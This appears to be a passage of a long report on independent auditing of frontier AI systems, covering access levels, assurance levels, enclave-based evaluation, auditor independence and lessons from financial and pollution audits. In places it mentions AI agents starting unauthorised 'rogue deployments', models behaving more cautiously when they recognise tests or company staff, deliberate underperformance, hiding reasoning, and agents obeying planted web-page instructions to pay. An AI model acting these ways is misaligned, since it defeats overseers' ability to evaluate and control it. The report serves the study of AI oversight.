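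METR also tried organizing an assessment around companies instead of released models. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave it access to their most capable internal models, with the raw chain of thought, and information about how staff used and monitored them. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concludes that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment" (agents running without human knowledge or permission) but could not have made it highly robust against efforts to stop it.

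The four companies could not veto METR's report, but they could redact their own information. Until a company approved the disclosure of its information, it could also leave unannounced, so readers cannot tell whether another company joined and left. METR acknowledged that it had sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and that its need for good relationships with the companies had influenced these judgements.

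### The gpt-oss review

Anyone can download the weights of OpenAI's gpt-oss models and retrain them. In 2025, OpenAI tested what an attacker could do by retraining the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. Outsiders would have needed a great deal of computing power to repeat this, so OpenAI asked them to review its methods and results instead.

METR (2025) made 17 recommendations to OpenAI's researchers and its internal Safety Advisory Group. OpenAI had required each recommendation to concern catastrophic risk, to improve the search for dangerous abilities or add tests, and to be feasible within 14 business days using data that OpenAI could obtain. A recommendation for a three-month study, for example, would have been out of scope.

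METR had much more freedom in the Anthropic review, where it could dispute the conclusion itself and question the company about how it had trained the model, but Opus 4 was already available to customers by then. The gpt-oss reviewers had less to say about whether the models were safe enough, but their advice arrived while OpenAI could still act on it. An appendix to the document OpenAI published with the models lists the recommendations it implemented. Timing matters even more than usual for a model whose weights anyone can download, because the company cannot recall the copies.

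## How access determines what an audit can conclude

What auditors can see, and how long they have to examine it, limits what they can honestly conclude. METR could ask Anthropic for details of how the company had trained the model, which is how it discovered that Anthropic's first answer about training pressure was wrong. An auditor with access only to the public product could not have discovered this.

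### What each kind of access can reveal

With black-box access, the auditor sends requests to the system and sees only its outputs. The auditor can measure how often the computer-operating agent pays without approval when a web page contains instructions to do so, but can't rule out a secret phrase that makes the agent misbehave, because nobody can try every possible phrase.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that every audit needs at least black-box access, because it provides concrete evidence about the specific system. It also says the results are guaranteed to reflect how the system behaves in practice. That seems too optimistic now that models can often recognise a test. Their behaviour may also depend on who is using them. Krywko reported in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that the research group Transluce gave models the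 same tasks while varying the user's identity, and found that they tended to answer AI company employees more cautiously. The effects were small on average, but an auditor working through an employee's account might see a slightly safer agent than customers get.

Grey-box access adds some of the model's internals, such as the probabilities it assigns to each possible next word. Suppose the agent asks for approval in all 50 of the auditor's tests. The auditor can't tell from the outputs alone whether the agent's chance of failing to ask is one in a hundred or one in a million, but often can with the probabilities. The auditor still can't determine from the probabilities whether the company trained the model to keep suspicious thoughts out of its written reasoning.

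White-box access covers all the model's internals, including its weights. The auditor can calculate which changes to a planted instruction would make the agent more likely to obey it, which is much faster than guessing. The auditor can also retrain a copy to see whether the model still has a dangerous ability that it normally refuses to use. This helps the auditor judge how badly the agent could behave if a skilled attacker got hold of it. But the weights contain no record of who approved the launch, and white-box access usually doesn't include the training data.

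Access to documents and staff can fill some of these gaps. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) calls this "outside-the-box" access. An auditor can use it to find out whether anyone raised an objection before the launch, but not whether the agent will obey a kind of planted instruction that nobody at the company has tried. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that giving an auditor a million documents is as useless as giving none, and that auditors mainly need access to people. An engineer can point out the documents that matter, but an auditor who relies on that engineer may miss other important ones.

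People also use these labels inconsistently. Brundage and colleagues describe the access in their lowest assurance level as black-box, even though it includes the model's chain of thought and output probabilities. Readers therefore need a list of what the auditor saw.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose a scale that combines access with time and methods. The costs and dates below are loose estimates they made in January 2026. The dates for the top two levels assumed that significant investment would begin soon.

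| Level | Duration | Typical access | Estimated cost | Feasible from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited assurance | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, and limited internal information about it | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already feasible |
| AAL-2, moderate assurance | Months at least | Some internals of key systems, safety cases, decision records, and staff in several departments | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
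| AAL-3, high assurance | Several years | All models' internals, training data, and any process or decision | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high assurance | Continuous | The same, with tamper-evident records and inspections at short notice | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

At AAL-1, the auditor runs private tests, does some red-teaming, reads what the company provides and interviews a few key people. The auditor might conclude, for example, that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. An audit at this level can catch dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, and glaring gaps between the company's policies and its paperwork. It is likely to miss abilities that take more skill to elicit, and it can't detect deliberate concealment, because the auditor accepts much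 of what the company says without checking it.

An AAL-2 auditor relies mainly on direct evidence. The auditor repeats a sample of the company's tests, attacks the system at greater length, and looks for signs that the model is underperforming on purpose. They also compare statistical patterns in the outputs of the audited model and the one customers use, to check that they are the same model. A typical conclusion is that the auditor reproduced the company's tests and confirmed that the company followed its release procedure for this launch. These checks can reveal sloppy work and favourable results picked from many runs. But the auditor examines only samples, so they can miss problems elsewhere. They can also miss a secret training run or a sophisticated fraud.

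At AAL-3, the lead auditor stays for years, may examine anything, and reviews major decisions as the company makes them. With good enough records of the company's chip use, the auditor could conclude that the company has hidden no training run above an agreed size. The auditor would also find most corner-cutting, but could still be fooled if several parties colluded or if someone had tampered with the monitoring equipment or the chips.

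AAL-4 audits use methods from arms control. Several independent teams make unannounced inspections, take sample chips apart to look for tampering, and offer rewards to whistleblowers. They could conclude that a company has kept to an agreed limit on training models for dangerous tasks, even assuming it would try hard to hide a violation. They could still miss an evasion method that no expert had thought of. Brundage and colleagues think governments might need this level to verify an agreement between the United States and China.

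They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI, and want the leading companies to reach AAL-2 soon. A higher level isn't always worth the money. If an AAL-1 audit costs $400,000 and an AAL-2 audit costs $1 million, the AAL-2 audit is worth the extra $600,000 only if it reduces the chance of missing a $100 million flaw by at least 0.6 percentage points. That threshold is low for a company with millions of customers, but few hospitals could justify paying for such an audit on their own.

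No auditor appears to have publicly claimed AAL-2 for an audit in 2026. METR's Frontier Risk Report is probably the closest candidate, because METR had access to internal models at four companies. However, the report concentrated on rogue deployments, and it is unclear whether METR also repeated the companies' tests or checked their release decisions, as AAL-2 requires. Six companies have agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31, as Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. Even if those auditors aim for AAL-2, an audit that takes months would be very unlikely to finish before 2027.

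### Why companies hesitate to give access

Companies have good reasons to limit what auditors see. A copy of the weights could be worth billions of dollars to a rival. The agent's logs contain customers' bank statements, which privacy law may prevent the company from sharing. Records of biological tests may include dangerous instructions, and export controls can restrict which foreign nationals may see some technical information. An auditor who works for several companies might also carry ideas from one to another, even without meaning to.

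Auditors also need to keep their test questions secret, because a company that sees them may train on them, deliberately or by accident, and the next score will then mean little. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that existing arrangements protect evaluators' secrets especially badly.

Before a merger, companies in other industries often let a "clean team" read confidential files, and keep its members out of decisions in which they could exploit what they learned. An AI company could similarly let two auditors read its training methods on monitored computers in a locked room on its premises, while the rest of the audit team sees only their conclusions. Confidentiality agreements can make auditors liable for leaks, and a professional body could bar those who mishandle secrets.

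These arrangements are slow and leave the company with considerable control. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025) notes that they typically require lengthy legal agreements, a secure site or significant limits on the questions researchers can ask. A company can instead build a special interface for auditors, but *Privacy-preserving third-party audits on Unreleased Digital Assets with PySyft* points out that the company can then decide which audits the interface supports and reject other requests as too expensive.

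### Testing a model inside a secure enclave

A secure enclave is a sealed part of a computer that even the machine's owner can't normally look into. The manufacturer builds secret keys into the chip. The chip encrypts everything the enclave holds in memory and signs a digital fingerprint of the software running inside, so outsiders can check that it is the software they agreed to.

To run an evaluation in an enclave, the company and the evaluator both check the fingerprint. The company then uploads its model, the evaluator uploads the test questions, and each approves the code the other wants to run. The enclave runs the test, sends the results to whoever the two sides agreed on, and shuts down. If everything works, the company never sees the questions and the evaluator never sees the weights.

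OpenMined, a non-profit that develops software for this purpose called PySyft, tried it in 2024 with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute. In place of their secrets, they used the old public model GPT-2 and five rows of a public biology dataset. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) reports that the process took just over 28 minutes, even with everyone on the same call. Transferring the files and running the test took 71 seconds of that. People spent most of the rest agreeing on what to run.

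In August 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced a test in which both sides had real secrets. Google DeepMind supplied a proprietary model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. AVERI, the institute that Miles Brundage founded, tested it with unpublished questions about weapons, cyberattacks, self-harm and other dangers. The questions came from MLCommons, an industry body that develops AI benchmarks, and no model had ever processed them. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a separate test with its own questions. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, Google could see neither the questions nor the answers.

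*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026), the technical report on the pilot, describes the pilot's weaknesses. AVERI could not inspect all of Google's code, because some of it was proprietary and too difficult to replace, but agreed to go ahead anyway. Google also ran the cloud service and helped to verify the enclave's fingerprint. AVERI therefore still had to trust Google, whose model it was testing, though less than if it had sent Google the questions. The pilot used a single graphics chip, while the largest models need many working together. Everyone who wrote the report works for an organisation that took part, and the report gives no scores for the model.

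The pilot also addressed only part of the access problem. AVERI could keep its questions secret, but it still judged the model by its answers, much as a black-box tester would. An enclave could in principle let auditors study a model's internals without copying them, but it can't make an employee speak candidly or show that the company has disclosed every model it owns. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation has since agreed to work with OpenMined on such methods, according to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations*.

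Some researchers would rather give auditors the same access as staff. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies with access comparable to that of the companies' own risk teams. More than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which would give evaluators the same access as highly privileged employees, including private conversations with relevant staff, with an exception for sensitive data belonging to customers and other third parties. Embedded evaluators would find it much easier to learn whom to ask, though Chiodo worries that they would befriend the staff and become reluctant to criticise them.

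### How to read an audit report

The hospital's manager should first check the scope of the report on the agent. The report should state which version and settings the auditor tested, which risks the audit covered, and what it left out and why. If the auditor tested payments but not the handling of medical records, the hospital can't conclude anything about patients' privacy from a clean result.

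The manager should next ask whether the auditor's conclusions would still hold if an assumption behind them were false. The auditor may have assumed that the company's logs were complete, or that customers would receive the tested version. If the logs leave out failed payments, for example, the auditor's count of unauthorised payments may still be right, but the logs would no longer support a conclusion about how honestly the agent reports failures.

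The report should also state its assurance level, its reservations and its reasoning. If it says "We found no unauthorised payments", the reader needs to know whether the auditor watched 30 sessions or 3,000, because the finding covers only what the auditor examined. Brundage and colleagues also want the report to recommend fixes for any problems and give enough detail for another auditor with the same access to repeat the key steps.

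Most readers will see only a summary of the audit report. Brundage and colleagues suggest that the board and relevant executives receive the full report, while the company publishes a shorter version that the auditor confirms is fair. This confirmation matters because a company could remove the auditor's reservations and leave every remaining sentence true. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), OpenAI had the final say over what its system cards included from outside testers' reports.

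Amodei's proposal would let Anthropic redact proprietary, legally privileged or security-sensitive information, but not a finding merely because it was unfavourable. Chiodo thinks reserving any right to redact defeats the purpose. That seems too strict, because a report could contain instructions for breaking into the company. The AI Evaluator Forum's letter would allow redactions only to protect certain critical interests, such as security and privacy, and only through a process with a time limit.

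Companies may also refuse to show the auditor something. In financial auditing, an auditor who can't get enough evidence must qualify the opinion or, if the gap could affect the accounts as a whole, decline to give one. Brundage and colleagues want AI auditors to follow these precedents and to count a refusal against the company if it lacks adequate justification (an "adverse inference").

If the agent's maker won't hand over its payment logs because they contain customers' names, the auditor could accept logs with the names removed. If the company refuses those too and gives no good reason, the auditor should report that it asked for the logs, the company refused, and the company's claim about payments is unsupported. A company might have a legitimate reason that it can't explain without revealing confidential information, so Brundage and colleagues also want a fair way to arbitrate such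 disputes.

### What the public thinks an audit guarantees

In accounting, the "expectations gap" is the difference between what the public expects of an audit and what the auditor has promised. The same gap could arise with AI. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 agents have a serious flaw, and an audit detects 60 percent of the flawed agents and never flags a sound one. The audit will pass all 900 sound agents and 40 flawed ones, so about 4.3 percent of the agents that pass have a serious flaw. An audit that detects 90 percent would reduce this to about 1.1 percent. Both audits are useful, but neither justifies telling patients that an agent is safe.

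The word "audit" may add to the confusion. Brundage and colleagues concede that AAL-1 work would not qualify as an audit by the standards of some other fields. A company might still put "independently audited" on its website without mentioning that the audit lasted three weeks and covered one product. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than people.

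But auditors shouldn't blame every disappointment on unrealistic expectations. If the hospital's auditor promised to test payments but never tried a slow-loading page, the hospital has good reason to complain when the agent pays twice. Clearer wording would help readers who expect too much, but an auditor who tests too little needs to do better work and be held accountable for it.

### Why conclusions expire

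An accurate conclusion can become outdated within days if the company changes the system after the audit, a problem called configuration drift. Brundage and colleagues therefore want each certificate to list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and safety settings. If one of these changed materially, the certificate would be flagged or downgraded until an auditor reviewed the change. The company would warn the auditor of planned changes so that a routine update wouldn't have to leave customers without a valid certificate.

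Repeating the whole audit after every update would be far too expensive, so one proposal is to check each part of the company about as often as it changes. Decision-making, safety culture and security arrangements change slowly, so a thorough review of them once or twice a year may be enough. A new training run, a release or a serious incident would trigger a separate review. Software would continuously monitor what changes fastest, such as the agent's settings and behaviour.

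The continuous check of the agent could run 100 simulated payment sessions a day. Suppose the agent normally pays without approval in one session in a thousand, and an update raises this to one in a hundred. If a single failure set off the alarm, there would be a false alarm about every ten days. Requiring two failures on the same day would reduce this to about one every seven months, and the alarm would still go off about four days after the update, on average. But at 10,000 real sessions a day, many customers could lose money in those four days if hostile web pages are common. The auditor could shorten the delay by running more simulated sessions, or the company could release updates to a few customers first.

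Continuous monitoring can't replace the slower reviews, because the payment test would not reveal that the company had quietly removed its security team's power to stop a launch. An annual review, in turn, would not catch a filter that failed last Tuesday. Auditors also have no agreed rule for which changes are large enough to justify suspending a certificate. Access to banking software clearly is and a new menu colour clearly isn't, but a small improvement in the model's general ability is much harder to judge. If auditors suspended certificates for every minor update, customers would probably start ignoring the suspensions.

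## Who chooses, pays and supervises the auditor

The company that makes the computer-operating agent will probably choose its own auditor, pay the bill and decide what the auditor may see. If the company dislikes the report, it can hire a different firm next year. An auditor can do honest work under these conditions, but outsiders can't easily tell whether it did.

### How an auditor loses its independence

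An auditor that earns a third of its income from one AI company has a strong financial reason not to upset it. Even if its fee doesn't depend on the findings, the auditor could lose next year's contract over a harsh report. Brundage and colleagues therefore consider such a fee necessary but not sufficient.

Refusing the company's money doesn't make an auditor fully independent, because the auditor still needs the company to grant access. Developers take part in outside testing voluntarily, so a non-profit that hopes to test the next model has a reason to soften its criticism of the current one. METR admitted to some of this pressure in its Frontier Risk Report. A right to veto publication, which Anthropic had over two of METR's reviews, adds to the pressure even if the company never uses it.

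The auditor may also have sold the company advice. A firm that helped design the agent's payment confirmations and then audits them is checking its own work, and a bad finding would embarrass both the firm and its client.

Other conflicts affect individual staff. Kahn reported that the few people with the right mix of skills often get lucrative offers from the companies they would audit. People who move from an AI company to an auditor may still own shares in their former employer, and shares in a private company are hard to sell quickly. A tester with $1 million in shares would lose $50,000 if a bad report cut the company's value by 5 percent.

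*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) describes many such ties around the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of twelve research organisations. For example, Rajiv Dattani sits on METR's board, used to be its chief operating officer, and was a founding adviser to Transluce, which chairs the Forum. *Frontier AI Auditing* also lists Dattani as working for the AI Underwriting Company, which writes a standard for auditors to use. Such overlaps are hard to avoid in a small field. They don't show that anyone changed a finding, but a hospital manager reading an audit report can't rule that out.

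Desai (2026), who heads a firm that sells AI audits, wrote in *Schellman CEO* that "independence isn't something you simply declare." An auditor has to demonstrate it by giving others something to check.

| Source of pressure | What an auditor might declare | What others could check |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | "The company chose us on merit" | Whether the company dropped its last auditor after a bad report |
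| Payment | "Our fee doesn't depend on our findings" | How much of the auditor's income comes from this company |
| Access | "We saw what we needed" | Which requests the company refused |
| Publication | "These are our own conclusions" | Whether the contract lets the company veto or edit the report |
| Other business | "We manage conflicts carefully" | Every consulting contract between the two in recent years |
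| Jobs and shares | "Our staff have high ethical standards" | A register of shareholdings, past employers and job offers |

### The Gujarat experiment

Some of the best evidence that these arrangements affect what auditors report comes from factories in India. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) describe a two-year experiment they ran with Gujarat's environmental regulator. Since 1996, the state had required highly polluting plants to submit a yearly audit. An auditor visited each plant in three seasons, measured pollutants in its waste water and chimney gases, and sent a report to the plant and the regulator. The plant chose and paid the auditor.

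The system had strong formal safeguards. Auditors needed a new certificate every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for filing false reports. But plants paid an average of about $480 for an audit, while proper measurements at a typical textile plant cost roughly $800, so many auditors were probably not taking all the readings they reported.

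The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers chose 233 of them at random for a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system made four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900, enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges, which did not compete for this work, repeated a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
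- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings best matched the repeat checks received about $1,050 per audit, the next quarter $800, and the least accurate quarter $700.

Late in the second year, the researchers also sent checkers to a sample of plants under the old system, without telling the auditors. The auditors had reported that 93 percent of these plants were within the legal limit for particulates, the fine solid matter in chimney gases, but the checkers found 59 percent above it. Most of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, low enough to show compliance but not so low as to raise suspicion.

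| Result | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' particulate readings between 75 and 100 percent of the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Checkers' particulate readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants that auditors falsely put within the limit | 29% | about 5% |

The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80 percent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution at plants under the new one. This makes it unlikely that the new system simply attracted more honest firms.

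About six months after the last audits, plants under the new system were also polluting less than plants under the old one, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Nearly all of the improvement was in water pollution. A few extremely dirty plants under the old system account for part of the difference. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the difference shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

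The share of readings within the limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could easily be chance. The dirtiest plants had cut their pollution the most, but often not by enough to comply. This fits how the regulator punished plants. For readings over ten times the limit, more than 70 percent of its actions were closure warnings or orders to cut off the power, compared with less than 10 percent for readings just above the limit.

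Because the changes were introduced together, Duflo and colleagues could not isolate the effect of each one. Paying auditors for accuracy probably helped, since reported pollution jumped when it began. The researchers tentatively estimated that the new system cost $1,300 per plant and produced benefits worth $7,300. They also warned that the effect might weaken over a longer period, for example if auditors and checkers began to collude.

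### What carries over to AI

AI companies choose their auditors much as Gujarat's plants did, so there is good reason to expect some of the same distortion. Nobody knows how much, and Gujarat's 29 percent rate of false findings is not an estimate of the rate in AI audits.

Random assignment needs enough qualified auditors to choose from. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, while only one or two organisations may be able to test properly whether a model helps people build biological weapons. If only one qualifies, a neutral body would have to choose the same auditor as the company would. A new auditor also needs time to learn how a company works, and Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in such cases.

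A bigger difference is that Gujarat had a numerical limit for each pollutant and standard ways to measure it, while AI auditors have no agreed limit for how often an agent may obey planted instructions. Honest auditors can also disagree by chance alone. If two auditors each try 100 planted instructions on an agent that obeys 3 percent of them, their counts will differ by four or more about one time in seven. Paying auditors to match a checker's results could therefore penalize honest auditors. It could also encourage them to copy the checker's methods and miss any problems the checker misses.

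Repeat checks seem easier to adapt, if the checker gets the same model version, settings and records. The checker could rerun some tests and read the logs for failures that the auditor left out. If checkers repeat one audit in five at random, an auditor who slants five reports has a 67 percent chance of having at least one of them checked. But someone also has to act on the results. Gujarat's regulator had cut off electricity to about one plant in ten in the year before the study, so plants had reason to fear an accurate report.

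### Enron, Wirecard and the US audit regulator

Accountants have struggled with these conflicts for much longer than AI auditors have. The American energy company Enron collapsed in 2001 after hiding debts and exaggerating its profits. It had paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting, and Andersen audited work that it had helped design. According to *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025), Andersen ignored signs of fraud to avoid upsetting a valuable client.

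Andersen's worldwide revenue was roughly $9 billion a year, so Enron supplied less than 1 percent of it. A limit on how much a firm earns from one client would not have caught this problem. The pressure probably fell mostly on the partners and local office whose success depended on Enron. An AI auditor with many clients could have the same weakness.

Wirecard, a German payments company, collapsed in 2020 after admitting that €1.9 billion of its reported cash probably did not exist. Its auditor, EY, had approved its accounts for years. Brundage and colleagues cite both scandals as examples of how the wish to keep large clients can distort an auditor's judgement. Wirecard also illustrates why auditors need evidence from someone other than the client. A financial auditor can ask a bank about an account, and an AI auditor could ask a cloud provider which models it has been running for the developer.

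After Enron collapsed, the US Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. It created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a private non-profit that decides which firms may audit listed companies, inspects their work and can fine them. The act also restricted the consulting that auditors could sell to audit clients and made a committee of the company's board, instead of its managers, responsible for hiring the auditor. It bars a firm from auditing a company if the company's chief executive or a top finance executive worked on its audit for that firm in the past year.

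The company still chooses and pays its auditor. Three former chairmen of the US Securities and Exchange Commission wanted to make companies change audit firms periodically, but Congress did not adopt the idea. PCAOB inspectors have repeatedly criticised careless work and box-ticking that could miss deeper problems. Audits also still have a weak record of detecting fraud.

Credit ratings involve a similar conflict. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. Their ratings of the same company differed more when the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

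### Changing who pays and who chooses

Koivula and Tlaie propose a common fund that would select and pay the assessors. Each leading developer would contribute 0.05 percent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or about $10 million to $50 million. At the prices Brundage and colleagues estimate, even $10 million would pay for at least 16 AAL-1 audits, so the main difficulty would be finding auditors.

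The fund would stop a company from choosing a lenient auditor, but the industry would still finance it. Koivula and Tlaie want an independent non-profit to run the fund, with advice from both industry and civil society. They would also rotate assessors after a set period and give them a protected channel for reporting interference. But if contributions were voluntary, a company could leave after a bad report, so a compulsory levy would be safer. Koivula worked at the Future of Life Institute and Tlaie at SaferAI when they made the proposal, and both organisations grade AI companies.

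Customers could also pay. If 1,000 hospitals split the cost of a $400,000 audit of the agent, each would owe $400, but each would be tempted to let the others pay. Insurers could pay too, because they lose money when they underestimate a risk. However, they have less reason to pay for tests of harms that their policies exclude, and these may include the worst disasters.

Philanthropists pay for much of the current work, which makes evaluators less dependent on the companies but more dependent on donors. Donors can also have interests in AI. AVERI, for example, told Kahn that it had received donations from current and former employees of frontier AI companies, but none from executives. Brundage and colleagues think there is too little evidence to recommend any one payment model. In January they called for progress on alternatives by the end of 2026.

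### Disclosure and cooling-off periods

Disclosure is the cheapest remedy and requires no extra experts. A public register could list each auditor's clients, shareholdings and former employers. This would help readers judge a report, but it would not remove the conflict of interest. A hospital manager may not know how much to discount a finding by someone who used to work for the agent's maker.

Stricter rules are hard to apply because the industry is small. In other fields, an auditor's independence typically comes into question when one client supplies 10 or 15 percent of its fees. An auditor that works only for frontier companies, with equal fees from each, would need at least seven clients to stay below 15 percent and eleven to stay below 10. Only six companies have agreed to hire auditors under the White House accord. The auditor could take on other kinds of client, or regulators could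 set a higher limit for AI.

Cooling-off periods, which make people wait before moving between a company and its auditor, also reduce the number of experts available. If 100 people could do this work and each AAL-2 audit occupied ten of them for four months, they could complete 30 audits a year. Excluding 40 of them because they had recently worked in the industry would reduce that to 18. A narrower rule could ban people only from auditing their former employer, but they might still own shares in that company and gain from a bad report on a rival.

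Brundage and colleagues suggest letting recent employees do specific technical tasks under a lead auditor who owns no shares in the company. They would also accept other departures from the usual rules if the auditor explains them prominently. Miles Brundage told Kahn that auditors could form mixed teams from accounting firms, cybersecurity companies, AI safety non-profits and universities. Such a team needs fewer people with expertise in every area, but someone still has to notice problems that no single specialism covers.

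### Accreditation and an "auditor of auditors"

Accreditation is a formal finding that a person or organisation is competent to do a particular kind of work. Brundage and colleagues propose a basic qualification in AI systems, auditing methods and ethics, and further qualifications in subjects such as biosecurity. People without the basic qualification could still help with limited tasks, which would let academics gain experience and earn extra income.

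An exam could quickly test whether an auditor knows how to sample release records, but it is much harder to certify skill at finding dangers that nobody has anticipated. AISI considers the science too immature for outside evaluations to certify that an AI system is safe, and accredited auditors have to rely on the same science. Expensive qualifications could also drive out small non-profits that do good technical work and leave auditing to large firms that know more about paperwork.

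Auditors also need supervision after they qualify. Brundage and colleagues want an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB. It would set standards subject to final government approval, inspect audits, fine bad auditors and withdraw their credentials. It could pay more than the civil service, and several governments could appoint its board members so that no single government controlled it. Many board members would come from outside the AI and auditing industries.

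A body that inspects audits would have to recruit from the same small group of experts as the auditors. Repeating one audit in ten would take roughly 10 percent more labour, which seems manageable, but fully inspecting every audit would take far too many people. Creating the body would also require legislation. Until then, funders could pay watchdogs to publish comparisons of audits, including whether different auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence. Publicity has limits, though, and weak enforcement has already undermined a New York City law that required AI audits.

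### Legal protection for good-faith testers

A tester who tries to make the agent steal money may break the company's terms of use, even if the tester uses only their own account. The company could suspend the account or sue. An auditor with a $500,000 contract might also fear a lawsuit over a report that cut the company's market value by millions. That auditor might reasonably turn down the riskiest systems, which most need an audit.

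A "safe harbour" is a rule that protects people from legal action if they meet certain conditions. For AI testers, these could include disclosing flaws responsibly and not misusing private data. Brundage and colleagues also want protection from account suspensions, because testers need accounts to do their work. Companies could promise much of this in their contracts without waiting for a new law. This would cost little and might attract more testers by making the work less risky.

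But legal protection for testers needs limits. The people and organisations that AI agents attacked during AISI's July exercise had not agreed to take part, and the testers' good intentions would do little to help someone whose data an agent had stolen. Brundage and colleagues also warn against a rule that leaves neither the developer nor the auditor liable for harm that the audit should have prevented. For example, if the hospital's auditor never ran the payment tests it reported, a law meant for careful testers should not protect it.

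### Standards available in 2026

The AI Evaluator Forum published its first standard, AEF-1, in December 2025. Transluce's *Governance* page describes it as a standard and checklist for independent evaluations. AEF-1 requires evaluators to disclose potential conflicts of interest, including financial dependence. A report that meets the standard identifies the evaluator, the scope, and any limits on access or publication.

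AEF-1 has significant gaps, as Bak-Coleman argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026). Its employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and an evaluator's donors can have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. It also can't stop a company from using future access to influence a current evaluation. The employment and donor gaps would be fairly easy to close with a longer disclosure form, but companies could still use access as leverage as long as they could refuse it at will.

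In a September 2026 letter, the AI Evaluator Forum set stricter conditions for evaluators who work inside AI companies. It said these evaluators should have full editorial control, do no other significant business with frontier companies, and accept no reward that depends on their findings. It also said frontier companies should not own or govern them. The Forum wants several evaluation organisations at each company, which would let readers see where they disagree but would need even more experts.

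Accountants are entering the field too. The AICPA, the professional body for American accountants, and the AI Underwriting Company (AIUC) have announced a joint offering. It combines a SOC 2 examination, in which an accountant reports on a company's controls over areas such as security and privacy, with certification against AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents. Technical testers repeat their tests every quarter. AIUC-1 is more relevant to the hospital than a general management certificate because it covers topics such as resistance to attacks and limits on what the agent may do.

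AIUC writes the AIUC-1 standard, approves the auditors and works in insurance, so it has several interests in an audit's result. Certification to ISO/IEC 42001 separates some of these roles. The American accreditation body ANAB has accredited certifiers for that standard since September 2024, according to Sensiba, an audit firm with provisional approval to audit against AIUC-1.

Some customers of these audits are in the audit business. Fieldguide (2026), which sells AI agents to accounting firms, announced that Schellman had certified its agents against AIUC-1. Schellman was the first firm authorised to certify agents against it.

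The White House accord calls for outside auditors or evaluators. In November 2026, Schellman's chief executive, Avani Desai, objected that it does not specify who is qualified, what independence requires, or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of conflicts and independent reviews of audit quality.

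Schellman sells accredited AI audits and would probably gain business if the government required accreditation. The objection is still a good one, and anyone can check it against the accord's text. Desai also concedes that neither accountants nor technical evaluators are automatically qualified to assess every part of an AI system, and wants standards that smaller developers can afford. But a definition of "qualified" written mainly by accounting and certification firms could exclude groups such as METR, which have found problems that a conventional controls audit might miss.

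### Private auditors and government testers

A government tester doesn't need to win the company's next contract. It may also have access to information about threats that private auditors cannot get, especially in areas such as biological weapons. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology has launched a programme that tests models on data their developers have not seen, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*. This makes it harder for a developer to train a model to pass the tests.

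Brundage and colleagues nevertheless want private organisations to carry out most audits, with governments setting the rules and punishing bad auditors. They argue that most governments struggle to hire enough specialists and keep up with the technology. They also worry about giving one institution too much power over AI. Government testers can face political pressure, for instance when ministers want to attract an AI company's investment or buy its products.

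The argument about expertise is weaker in Britain. By Brundage and colleagues' own figures, AISI has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, while METR has roughly 21 to 50 staff and Apollo Research has 15 to 20. Few other governments have an institute like AISI, but its example suggests that funding and political will matter at least as much as whether the tester is public or private. Government institutes can also help private auditors improve. In July 2026, AISI announced that an international network of such institutes had completed its first guidance on best practice for outside evaluators.

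Government testers could also repeat a random share of private audits, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat, without competing for the work. They would need a legal right to see the same models and records as the auditor. AISI had no such right over Mythos 5.1 and could not test it before release.

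## What happened when New York City required audits of hiring software

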